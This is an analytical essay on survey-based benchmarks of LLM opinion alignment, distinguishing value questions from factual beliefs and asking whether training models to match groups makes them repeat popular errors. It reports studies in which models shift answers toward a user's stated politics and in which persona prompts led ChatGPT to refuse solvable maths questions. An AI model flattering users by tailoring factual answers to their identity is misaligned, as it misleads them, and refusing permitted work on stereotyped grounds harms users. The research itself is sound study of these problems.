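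The most relevant evidence on differences between countries comes from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, which removed World Values Survey questions that required personal experience or had objective answers, leaving 144. It then asked models to state a percentage for each answer option. GPT-5 had the highest average score across countries, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. Questions with objective answers can't explain this gap of 0.111, because they had been removed. Some of the remaining questions may concern disputed facts, such as the effects of immigration, so the filter does not rule out a smaller role for accuracy.

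The same study shows that a high score can have little to do with the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 for Chile, almost as high as for the United States. But the average of all countries' answers matched Chile even better than the model did. Chile's answers are close to the international average, so many different answer distributions would score well for it.

### When the question hardly matters

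Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a rival explanation, which is that a model that spreads its answers almost evenly resembles whichever group's answers are closest to even, as in their census experiment. This explanation involves neither accuracy nor political views.

The researchers tested this explanation on the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, using the original similarity measures. Groups with more even answers again scored higher, especially after the researchers averaged over different orders of the options. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models were closest to people who were moderate, had low incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. These groups also gave the most even answers in the ideology, income and religion categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, gave the least even answers in their categories.

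This is a strong explanation for the base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the later shift towards liberal and educated groups could also be an artefact, but the evidence for that is weaker. Three models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, did not follow the pattern before the correction for option order. All three had further training to follow instructions, and their initial training used more computing power than that of the other models. Santurkar and colleagues also report that their results held when they changed the order of the options.

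Accuracy and near-even answering lead to opposite predictions when one group is better informed about a belief item. Suppose 40% of one group and 16% of another choose the wrong option out of two. A model that is always correct has a similarity score of 0.60 with the first group and 0.84 with the second. A model that splits its probability evenly scores 0.90 and 0.66, so it appears closer to the group that makes more mistakes. Near-even answers can therefore hide an effect of accuracy, as well as make a model look politically biased.

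The critique still comes up in discussions of newer models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, repeats the warning that political answers can become statistically random after correcting for option order. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites the same problem, along with later work in which fine-tuning or persona prompts brought models' answers closer to people's.

### Current models and the person asking

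Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) is the most direct recent update of OpinionQA's results. In April 2026, they asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,540 questions from the same 15 Pew surveys. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 57–63% of the questions. The share was 75–82% on the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

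A rough calculation shows how many belief items it would take to explain this through accuracy. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which the correct answer is closer to Democrats' answers, and suppose that the model always answers these correctly. If it is closer to each party on half of the remaining questions, the share $p$ on which it is closer to Democrats is

$$p = s + \frac{1-s}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 2p - 1$$

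$s$ would have to be 14–26% for all 1,540 questions and 50–64% for the 293 most divisive ones. The first range is conceivable if one counts disputed beliefs as well as firm facts. The second would mean that at least half of the most divisive questions had correct answers that favoured Democrats, which seems unlikely for surveys with so many questions about policy and values. Any questions on which Republicans were closer to the truth would raise the required share further.

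Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the 500 most divisive questions with one added sentence, in which the asker said they were a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 falling to 14–15%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose to 85–93%.

The correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on who asks it. If accuracy had produced the original lean, the formula implies that 40–54% of these 500 questions would have correct answers closer to Democrats' answers. A model that kept answering them correctly could not have fallen to 15%. Either accuracy explained much less of the lean in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, or these models replaced correct answers with ones that suited a conservative user.

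The models may also have taken the added sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think this played some part, but doubt that it explains everything. In a separate test on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. Even with no identity given, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. Models' reports about their own behaviour can be unreliable, but the result suggests that an ordinary audit prompt may not be neutral.

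### A re-analysis that could separate the explanations

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have reported these default-answer results separately for belief and value items. A re-analysis would need little new data, because OpinionQA is public and Törnberg and Schimmel have released their data and code.

At least two people would classify each question as a belief, value, mixed or self-report item, without seeing how the models or the parties answered. For belief items with firm answers, they would also write an answer key that applied at the time of the survey. The researcher would then calculate the gap between two groups within each type. The total gap is the sum of these separate gaps, each multiplied by that type's share of the questions:

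$$A_2 - A_1 = \sum_k L_k\,(A_{2,k} - A_{1,k})$$

Here $L_k$ is the share of questions of type $k$, and $A_{1,k}$ and $A_{2,k}$ are the model's average scores for the two groups on those questions. If the total gap were 0.060 and the belief questions contributed 0.015, they would account for a quarter of it. The answer key would then show whether the model was closer to one group on those questions because it was right or because it shared that group's mistakes.

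The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Value items | Belief items with a known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | No consistent gap | Closer to the group with fewer errors |
| A political lean | Closer to the favoured group | Closer to the favoured group, even where it is wrong |
| Near-even answers | Closer to the group with more even answers | Closer to the group with more even answers, even where it is less informed |

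More than one explanation could be true, so the researcher should also repeat the questions with the options in different orders and with different kinds of asker. The belief items on which Republicans are more often right would be especially useful, because on these an accurate model should be closer to Republicans, while a model that simply favours Democrats' answers should not. If only a tenth of OpinionQA's questions had firm answers, that would leave about 150, many of them near-duplicates, so the researcher might need to add factual questions from other surveys to get a precise result.

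## What happens to accuracy when models are made to match a group

In Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, one sentence about a user's politics moved GPT-5's answers from mostly Democratic to mostly Republican. Researchers can also steer a model deliberately, by naming a group in the prompt or by training the model on a group's survey answers. Steering changes whose preferences the model gives on value items, and it could make the model repeat the group's mistakes on belief items, although in prompting experiments this happens less reliably than one might expect. Researchers who train models on survey data report that the models match groups much better, but they have mostly not checked what happens to accuracy.

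### Role-play and prediction

Santurkar and colleagues call their three ways of naming a group QA (an earlier survey answer), BIO (a short autobiography) and PORTRAY (an instruction to play a member of the group). In all three, the model has to role-play a member of the group rather than report what members think.

How closely a model matches a group depends heavily on the format. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared the three formats on OpinionQA's most contentious questions. The table gives the average 1-Wasserstein distance between four models' answers and those of 22 groups, where a lower distance means a closer match. The distance is 0.178 for an even spread over the options and 0.031 for a random resample of the real respondents.

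| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| BIO | 0.193 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.143 |
| PORTRAY | 0.195 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.209 |

With PORTRAY, the prompt that explicitly tells the model to play a role, three of the four models did worse than an even spread across the answer options. These are base models, not trained to follow instructions, so chatbots may do better with this prompt.

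Santurkar and colleagues' own steering score is more generous. For each question it keeps whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group:

$$S_m^G = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \max_{c}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_m(q;c),\, D_G(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt format, and the other symbols are those of the alignment score. On a belief item, taking the maximum selects the prompt that best reproduces the group's mistakes. Suppose 30% of a group is wrong on a two-option question, and the three prompts make a model wrong 5%, 20% and 60% of the time. Their scores are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.70, so the formula keeps 0.90. Santurkar and colleagues found only modest gains on 500 questions and 22 groups, even though the formula keeps the best score. Most models moved closer to the group named in the prompt, but groups that were badly matched by default generally remained less well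 matched than the others.

GlobalOpinionQA's country prompt is closer to a request for a prediction, and one reply that Durmus and colleagues print suggests that their model treated it as one. Asked how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model described what Russians "generally tend to" think and didn't claim to be Russian. But the prediction was poor. The model put 73.9% on "Morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russians chose, and 0.5% on "Morally acceptable", which 42.1% chose. With no country named, it had put only 0.8% on "Morally unacceptable", so naming Russia moved its answer in a stereotyped direction and much too far. Because this is a value question, the result misrepresents Russians without getting a fact about sex or marriage wrong. On a factual-belief question, the same kind of overshoot would make a country's people seem mistaken far more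 often than they are.

### Simulated people who know too much

A model that plays an ordinary person may also make too few mistakes. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) tried to repeat four well-known human experiments with simulated participants, whom they created by varying the name in the prompt. Three came out much as they had with real people. The fourth was on the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the typical guess of a large group is often close to the truth even though many individual guesses are far off.

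In that experiment, simulated participants answered general-knowledge questions. The answers from larger models, and from models with more training to suit users' preferences, were far more accurate than those of any real crowd. Aher and colleagues call this a *hyper-accuracy distortion*, and a later version of their paper also reports it for ChatGPT and GPT-4. They point out that it would affect the use of models in education and the arts, where a simulated pupil or fictional character should not know everything.

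The distortion makes sense because a name, or a label such as "a Canadian" or "a Republican", identifies the speaker in the prompt but not what that person doesn't know. Only 14.6% of the Canadians in the World Values Survey placed the International Monetary Fund in Washington, so a simulated Canadian who always does so is better informed on this point than about 85% of the real ones. Newer methods do not seem to have solved the problem, since the simulated respondents in the 2026 retirement study mentioned earlier were unrealistically good at compound interest.

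A model that answers factual questions correctly loses points on an opinion-survey benchmark when the group it is simulating gets them wrong. That is fair for a simulation, because a pollster who relied on the model would badly underestimate the group's mistakes.

### Personas that lower accuracy

Other experiments found the opposite effect: a persona made a model worse at tasks it could otherwise do. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gave four models 19 personas, such as an Asian person or a physically disabled person, and tested them on 24 sets of reasoning problems. With ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas showed a bias, and accuracy on some of the problem sets fell by more than 70%. Part of the loss came from refusals. For example, in the persona of a Black person, the model might reply that it couldn't answer because the question needed mathematical knowledge. GPT-4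 Turbo was the least affected model, but 42% of the personas still showed a bias.

These errors reflect stereotypes rather than the groups' own mistakes. Nobody had tested disabled people on the same problems and found that they did 70% worse. A persona can therefore lower a model's accuracy without bringing its answers any closer to the group's. Showing that a model has picked up a group's mistakes requires comparing its answers with the group's real ones.

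Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) found errors closer to those people make. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* tests eight models with eight personas for *motivated reasoning*, in which someone reasons towards the conclusion that suits their identity. It uses two tasks from studies of people. In the first, personas reduced the models' ability to tell true news headlines from false ones by up to 9%. In the second, models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read numerical evidence about gun control correctly when the right conclusion suited that persona's politics. Prompts meant to reduce the bias mostly failed.

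Both figures are maximums, so the typical effect was smaller. Still, the gun-control result is the clearest sign that naming a group can lead a model to make the kinds of errors that group makes. The prompt included the numbers, and the model could do the arithmetic, since it did so more often when the conclusion suited the named group.

A persona can also create differences between groups where none should exist. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?*, told seven models to rate, as a man or as a woman, how harmful various claims would be to specific groups of people. Some of the claims were harmless and obviously true or false, such as "A circle is round" and "The tallest tree on Earth touches Mars". The researchers expected no gender difference on these, but five of the models (Llama 3, Amazon's Titan and three versions of GPT-3.5) produced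 a significant one. GPT-4 and Mistral Large did not, but they also showed no significant difference on claims about abortion, where the researchers did expect one. Because the models rated harm and not truth, these results don't show that a persona made any model accept a false claim.

Neumann and colleagues propose a second check that needs no survey data. A model's answer for people in general should lie between its answers for men and for women. They tested this on four models with four divisive topics and four wordings of the "average person" prompt. Only 13 of the 64 combinations met this condition for at least 80% of the claims. The same check would work for error rates. If a model predicts that 20% of men, 30% of women and 40% of all adults are wrong about something, its predictions are inconsistent whatever the true figures are, assuming the population consists of those two groups.

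### How survey answers become a training target

A prompt affects one conversation, while training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for every prompt. Most of this training is *fine-tuning*, in which researchers train an existing model further on a narrower set of examples.

Suh and colleagues built their training examples from Pew polls. Each example contains a question, a group and the share of that group who chose each option. Their illustrative question is how likely it is nowadays that an employer will pass over a woman for a job or promotion in favour of a man who is no better qualified. They give the model the question, name the group (people in the American South, say) and read its probabilities for the answer letters. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the survey's percentages, and the training program adjusts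 the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss. The program repeats this over 3,229 questions and 22 groups.

Their loss is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the group that chose option $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's probability for it. The loss is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose.

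On a belief item this has an awkward consequence. Suppose again that 30% of a group is wrong on a two-option question. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has a loss of 0.32, and one that is wrong 1% of the time has a loss of 0.78. The more firmly a model holds to the truth, the larger the penalty. One can also work out which way training pushes. The model turns an internal score $z_i$ for each option into a probability, and the slope of the loss with respect to that score is

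$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = m_i - p_i$$

For the wrong option, the slope is $0.05 - 0.30 = -0.25$. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the wrong option's score, and the slope doesn't reach zero until the model is wrong 30% of the time.

The method works well for its purpose. On OpinionQA, whose surveys were not in the training data, the four models' distances fell to 0.106, 0.102, 0.096 and 0.094. Suh and colleagues describe the reduction as 32–46% against the best alternative method, though the averages for these four models are 32–40%. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama was closer to the groups than the untrained 70-billion-parameter one. The gains also extended to age groups missing from the training data and to questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, so the models had learned something general about how groups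 answer. If this also holds for belief items, such a model could predict a group's mistakes on questions outside its training data.

Suh and colleagues kept belief items in their data. They removed questions that had more than ten options, had withheld responses, or depended on an earlier question, but none of these filters depends on whether a question has a correct answer. The question about women's promotions is a belief item, which researchers can investigate by sending employers matched applications from men and women. The polls also covered coronavirus vaccines and climate change. The paper's main results measure only the distance from survey answers. They don't separate belief items from value items or include a test of factual accuracy after training.

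### Training on whole countries

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same loss to the World Values Survey. They used GlobalOpinionQA's prompt ("How would someone from Andorra answer the following question"), so they were asking the models for a prediction. They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries, then tested them on new countries, new questions or both.

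A repeat of the test replaced the country's name in the prompt with that of another country, chosen at random, to check whether the models used the name. Scores are one minus a Jensen-Shannon measure of difference, averaged over five test sets, so higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.789 |
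| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.819 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.826 | 0.795 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.822 | 0.796 |

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, 0.173 of the 0.210 gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Across the seven models, 47% to 90% of the gain remained. Much of what the models learned was therefore how people usually spread their answers across a survey question's options, and the rest was about particular countries. All the trained models also made countries look more alike than they are.

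The training data seem to have included the survey's three quiz questions, numbers 91 to 93. Cao and colleagues used questions 1 to 163 except 94 to 106, which gives the 150 they report, and Canada was one of the training countries. If the researchers dropped the "don't know" answers (their sample entry shows none), the target for the IMF question in Canada put about 65% on Geneva and 25% on Washington, which correctly predicts how Canadians who name a city answer.

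Cao and colleagues report that "accuracy" rose after training, and interpret this as better "alignment with the correct responses". These terms make the issue easy to miss, because a response counts as correct if it is the most common one in the country's survey. A model answering as a Canadian is therefore marked correct for saying, wrongly, that the IMF is based in Geneva. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the trained models still answered factual questions correctly. They do say that the models suit only this task, and that their study can't support claims about general use.

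### Rewarding the most common answer

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, trained models on OpinionQA by reinforcement learning. The model produces its own answers, and a program checks them against a poll and rewards those that match. Developers use the same technique for mathematics, where the program checks answers against known solutions.

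The model receives a question and a group, such as liberals, and makes several attempts at an answer, writing out its reasoning before each one. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer is the group's most common one and 0 otherwise, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Training then makes the attempts that scored above their batch's average more likely and the others less likely.

Llama 3 8B picked the group's most common answer 53.5% of the time before training and 72.3% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, without reasoning, reached 67.7%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 reached 66.3% with a prompt alone. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 55.7% to 70.2%.

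This target treats mistakes quite differently from the one that Suh and colleagues used. Suppose a model learns its target perfectly on a two-option belief item:

| Share of the group that is wrong | Model's error rate, trained on the distribution | Model's error rate, trained on the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 45% | 45% | 0% |
| 55% | 55% | 100% |

Rewarding a model for giving a group's most common answer removes a minority's mistake, but it turns even a narrow majority's mistake into the model's only answer. Which method harms accuracy more therefore depends on how many questions the majority gets wrong. The majority was right on most of the American National Election Studies items discussed earlier, so the reward would have taught a model the truth on those, but it would have taught a falsehood on the item about deportations. OpinionQA pairs every question with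 dozens of groups, so the program can also reward "true" for one group and "false" for another on the same question of fact.

Zhang and colleagues kept OpinionQA's belief items and checked the written reasoning in two ways. A second model predicted the answer from the reasoning alone, and agreed with the trained Llama's own answer 70.3% of the time, down from 79.1% before training. An automatic filter found offensive content in 0.15% of the samples. Neither check tested whether the claims in the reasoning were true, and the main results include no separate test of factual accuracy. This gap seems more serious here than in the other studies, because a model has to give the wrong answer to earn the reward on a question that most of a group gets wrong, and it may learn to write false reasons for that answer.

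### When nobody names a group

The training examples in all three studies named a group or a country, so none of the results show what a trained model would tell a user who asks where the IMF is without naming either.

Accuracy may change little, because a model can learn to answer one way when the prompt mentions Southerners and another way when it doesn't. Suh and colleagues found that their model did adapt its answers to the group named. They steered it towards one level of education at a time and compared its answers with those of people at each level. The match got worse as the gap in schooling grew, as it does between real people. The untrained model did not show this pattern.

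On the other hand, fine-tuning could also change the model's answers to prompts that name no group, because it changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. The loss covers only prompts that name a group, so it doesn't penalize changes to other answers. Cao and colleagues' test with the wrong country shows that much of the learning wasn't tied to the name in the prompt. But that test still used prompts for predictions about a named country, so it is weak evidence about how the model answers direct questions.

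ALPHA, the advertising study, is the closest thing to a test. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained chat models to predict which age group or state an advertisement would appeal to, and to rewrite advertisements for a different audience. They then asked the models survey questions without naming a group. On OpinionQA, the 13-billion-parameter model's score for the American public rose from 84.29 to 89.44 out of 100, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 86.18 to 88.43. Training on what groups respond to can therefore change a model's default answers, even without polls in the training data.

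As with the largest model's gain, the averages don't show whether the models adopted popular mistakes, changed their answers only on value items, or spread their probability more evenly. The paper's main results include no test of factual accuracy.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could ask a model factual questions with no group named, before and after training, and calculate how far it had moved towards the group's error rate:

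$$\kappa = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}}{e - m_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $m$ is the model's error rate on those questions and $e$ is the group's. A value of 0 means the model's error rate did not rise, and 1 means the model now errs as often as the group. If the group is wrong 30% of the time and the model's error rate rises from 5% to 12%, then $\kappa = 0.28$.

Some of that rise might have nothing to do with the group, because fine-tuning on almost anything can make a model forget things. The researchers would therefore need a second model trained only on value items. If its error rate went from 5% to 7%, its $\kappa$ would be 0.08, and the belief items would account for the remaining 0.20. They should also check which wrong answers the model gives. A model that had learned the Canadians' mistake would name Geneva, while one that had just become less reliable would name London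 about as often as Geneva.

The test should use a chat model. Suh and colleagues worked mainly with base models, which have no settled way of answering a user. They did train one chat model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and it also came to match the survey groups much better.

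## When a model should reproduce a group's mistakes

A health department deciding whether to pay for an information campaign might use a model to estimate how many adults think that most scientific evidence links childhood vaccines to autism. In the 2020 American National Election Studies, 10% of respondents chose that answer. If the simulated respondents always answered correctly, the estimate would be zero, and the department might not fund a campaign that people needed. A parent who asks a chatbot about vaccines, however, wants the correct answer.

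### Simulated respondents

The health department's problem is an argument for fidelity, because a model that stands in for survey respondents misleads the researcher unless it is wrong as often as they are. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) lists several such uses, including simulating populations, testing survey questions before real people see them, and studying the internet as a cultural artefact. Reproducing mistakes matters even more in simulated experiments. If the department wants to test whether a leaflet changes minds, it needs simulated readers who start out mistaken.

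The usual reply is that a model can predict a group's mistakes without sharing them. This reply works well when the model estimates percentages, but less well for the leaflet, where the model has to simulate a reader and voice the false belief in conversation. Even then, the researcher asked for the role and knows the model is playing one, so nobody is misinformed.

Which mistakes a model should copy depends on its purpose, since some wrong survey answers are guesses or signs of loyalty. A pollster testing a questionnaire wants all of them, including the answers of people who agree with any statement, because real respondents will behave the same way. Someone simulating how parents will act needs only the beliefs that parents act on. Few of those who chose the statement about autism were extremely confident of it, so a simulation in which 10% of parents refuse vaccines because of this belief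 could be far off even though it matches the poll perfectly.

### Distributional pluralism

Fidelity is an argument about research tools. Some researchers also want the models that the public uses to reflect the variety of human views. Sorensen and colleagues call a model *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a population $G$ if it is as likely to give any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as the population is:

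$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

They distinguish this from two other aims. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers in its reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone has chosen for it.

Sorensen and colleagues give several reasons for wanting pluralism. Developers usually train models to suit the average of people's ratings, which treats disagreement as noise. Many societies also value accepting competing views for its own sake, and unfairness can grow when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA only as a probe, but Sorensen and colleagues argue that developers may often want to increase a model's pluralism.

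This argument could also apply to some questions of fact. People who deal with local officials every day may know more about bribery in their country than foreign auditors do, and a model that repeats only the best-documented account would leave out what these people know. This is a good reason to treat popular beliefs as evidence, especially on belief items that are hard to check.

A model answering users' questions has little reason to give answers in proportion to their popularity. If it matched the Canadians who named a city when asked where the IMF has its headquarters, it would tell about 65% of users that the IMF is in Geneva. Each user would see only one answer, so those who asked because they didn't know would usually be misled, and Canadians who already believed the IMF was in Geneva would gain nothing. A random draw isn't very helpful on a value question either, since a user who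 asks about divorce would get one stranger's opinion. An Overton-pluralistic reply, which presents the range of reasonable answers, would at least show the user that people disagree.

Sorensen and colleagues write mostly about "values and perspectives", and they see less need for pluralism where there is a single correct objective. They don't propose that chatbots should spread popular errors. They warn that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat a harmful answer as often as the population gives it, and they suggest limiting the model to a range of reasonable answers.

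But this window would not reliably keep mistakes out. Under their definition, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Geneva counts as reasonable on popularity alone, because 37% of the Canadian respondents chose it. Their definition of a *correct* answer has a similar problem, because it includes both answers that someone can conclusively verify and answers that an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A mistake that nearly everyone shares would therefore count as correct. Sorensen and colleagues do allow developers to impose further restrictions, and a fact check could be one of them.

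Later works describe the aim differently. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) says that distributional pluralism means reflecting "population-level value distributions", which leaves out questions of fact. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) refers to "values, perspectives, and preferences", and a perspective could include factual beliefs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes only responses that roughly match a population's, and names OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as two widely used tests. Both tests contain belief items, so they don't suit a developer who wants to match people only on values.

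The same ambiguity affects Sorensen and colleagues' evidence. They compared models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions and suit people's preferences. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the answers of Google's Gemma 7B and those of the American public rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and the distance for Llama 2 13B rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Every model family they tested moved away from the answers of Americans, Japanese and Germans. They suggest that current training methods may reduce distributional pluralism. Much of the change probably came from models concentrating their probability on fewer options, which the researchers also observed. But some of it could reflect greater accuracy on belief items, which would appear in the averages as lost pluralism.

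### Two gentlemen and a duel

For decades, economists have studied the related question of how a society should combine its members' opinions when they differ in both what they want and what they believe. A common starting point is the *Pareto principle*, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, challenge it with the story of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either may back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If a gentleman thinks that his chance of winning is $p$, the duel is worth

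$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-5) = 6p - 5$$

to him. This is positive only if $p$ is above five-sixths, or about 83%. Each man is 85% sure that he will win, so each values the duel at 0.10 and prefers it to going home.

Their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. If the men agreed on the odds, their two chances would add up to 100% and the two values to $6 - 10 = -4$, whatever the odds were. At least one value would be negative, so at least one man would back out. With even odds, the duel is worth −2 to each of them. They agree to fight only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds.

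In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement *spurious unanimity* when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life and welcome that, while others value the old way of life and expect it to survive. Whichever group is wrong about the bridge's effects would have reason to change its mind if it learned the truth.

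An opinion poll would record 100% support for the bridge, and a model that always supported it would get a perfect score. Neither result would show that the respondents completely disagree about both the facts and the values. The same can happen with any mixed item, including the survey questions about whether immigration is good for a country's development.

The duel suggests that benchmarks should reward a model for matching people on values and for following the evidence on facts. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives the reason for treating the two differently. Since "tastes cannot be wrong", two people who trade because they like different things can both benefit. If they trade because they hold incompatible beliefs, at least one of them may be mistaken. The paper proposes that a unanimous preference should count only if some shared belief could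 justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because no shared view of the odds would lead both men to fight.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel. They don't say that society must stop it. Similarly, the popularity of a false belief is no reason for a model to assert it, but a developer can't determine from that alone how firmly the model should correct a user who holds the belief.

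### From average beliefs to the evidence

The 2004 theory gives less support to "follow the evidence" than one might expect. Gilboa and colleagues keep a restricted form of the Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. They prove that society satisfies this condition exactly when it combines values and beliefs separately, each as a weighted sum. For the probability of an event $E$, this means

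$$P_{\text{society}}(E) = \sum_i v_i\,P_i(E), \qquad \sum_i v_i = 1$$

where $P_i(E)$ is the probability that person $i$ assigns to the event and $v_i$ is that person's weight. No term in the formula stands for the evidence. If each Canadian who named a city for the IMF was certain of it and had equal weight, "society" would be about 65% confident in Geneva. The theory separates beliefs from values, but then averages the mistakes.

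Mongin has an example that shows why averaging beliefs can go wrong even when everyone agrees. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, note its colour in secret and put it back. Both know that 10% of the balls are white. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the total is then even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%.

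Now suppose both say 10%. The average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both must have drawn white. The total is therefore two, so the event that both people thought unlikely is certain. Neither reasoned badly, but each had only half of the evidence, and averaging their conclusions doesn't combine the two halves.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) applies the same criticism to the restricted Pareto condition, which can commit society to a preference that everyone would give up after pooling what they know. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) allows people to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but still constructs society's beliefs from those of its members. Supporters of separation therefore need to add to these theorems the premise that a belief should be based on all the available evidence, not only on other people's beliefs.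 Few would deny this premise for a question like the IMF's address.

### Words that describe and judge

Mongin's analysis treats beliefs and desires as independent of each other, and the theory behind the duel gives each person one set of probabilities and another of values. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that the two can be separated so cleanly. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he argued that facts and values are often *entangled*. His best-known example is the word "cruel". Calling a teacher cruel both describes how the teacher treats pupils and condemns it. One can't replace the word with a neutral description and a separate verdict, because someone who did not understand what is wrong with cruelty would not know which new cases to call cruel. Putnam added that scientists also rely on values, such as coherence and simplicity, when deciding which theory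 to accept.

If he is right, pollsters can't fix mixed items just by splitting each one into two questions. Mushkani (2026) raises a similar concern about AI benchmarks, which turn contested concepts such as safety, comfort and inclusion into categories. Someone who wants to know whether a street is safe can count accidents and assaults, but first has to decide whether to include harassment and whose fear matters. Those choices affect the "factual" answer before anyone collects data.

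*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) shows how common such questions are, with about 115,000 pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why sweatshops are "a net negative" for workers, and the other asks why they are necessary and even beneficial. The answer depends on wages and accident rates, but also on how much weight one gives to income compared with dignity. The researchers avoid the problem by scoring consistency, so a model does well if it expresses the same view in reply to both prompts or refuses both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model scored 19. The score takes no account of any population's opinions or of the facts, so a model that held firmly to a false claim about wages could still do well.

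The entanglement of facts and values is a serious objection to sorting every question into one category or the other, but a much weaker objection to sorting some of them. Putnam himself attacked the idea of a sharp dichotomy but accepted that one can draw the distinction for particular purposes. The location of the IMF's headquarters, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's values. A developer could follow the evidence on questions like that one and still admit that "Is this street safe?" needs another approach.

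### Who writes the answer key

Even on purely factual questions, someone has to decide which answer is correct, and that person has considerable power if a chatbot then gives the answer to millions of people. Politicians already dispute these decisions. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring US federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, but many of the people it criticised would say that their own views are accurate.

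One response is to restrict the answer key to easy cases. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (2023) considers only undisputed facts that readers can check in reliable sources such as dictionaries, textbooks and Wikipedia. Another would be to let several models vote, but the models may disagree too. According to Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks*, five leading models failed to agree on 63% of 1,000 claims that users submitted to a fact-checking platform. The figure needs independent confirmation because Lenz runs the platform and has an interest in showing that a single model isn't enough. People also tend to submit claims that are hard to judge.

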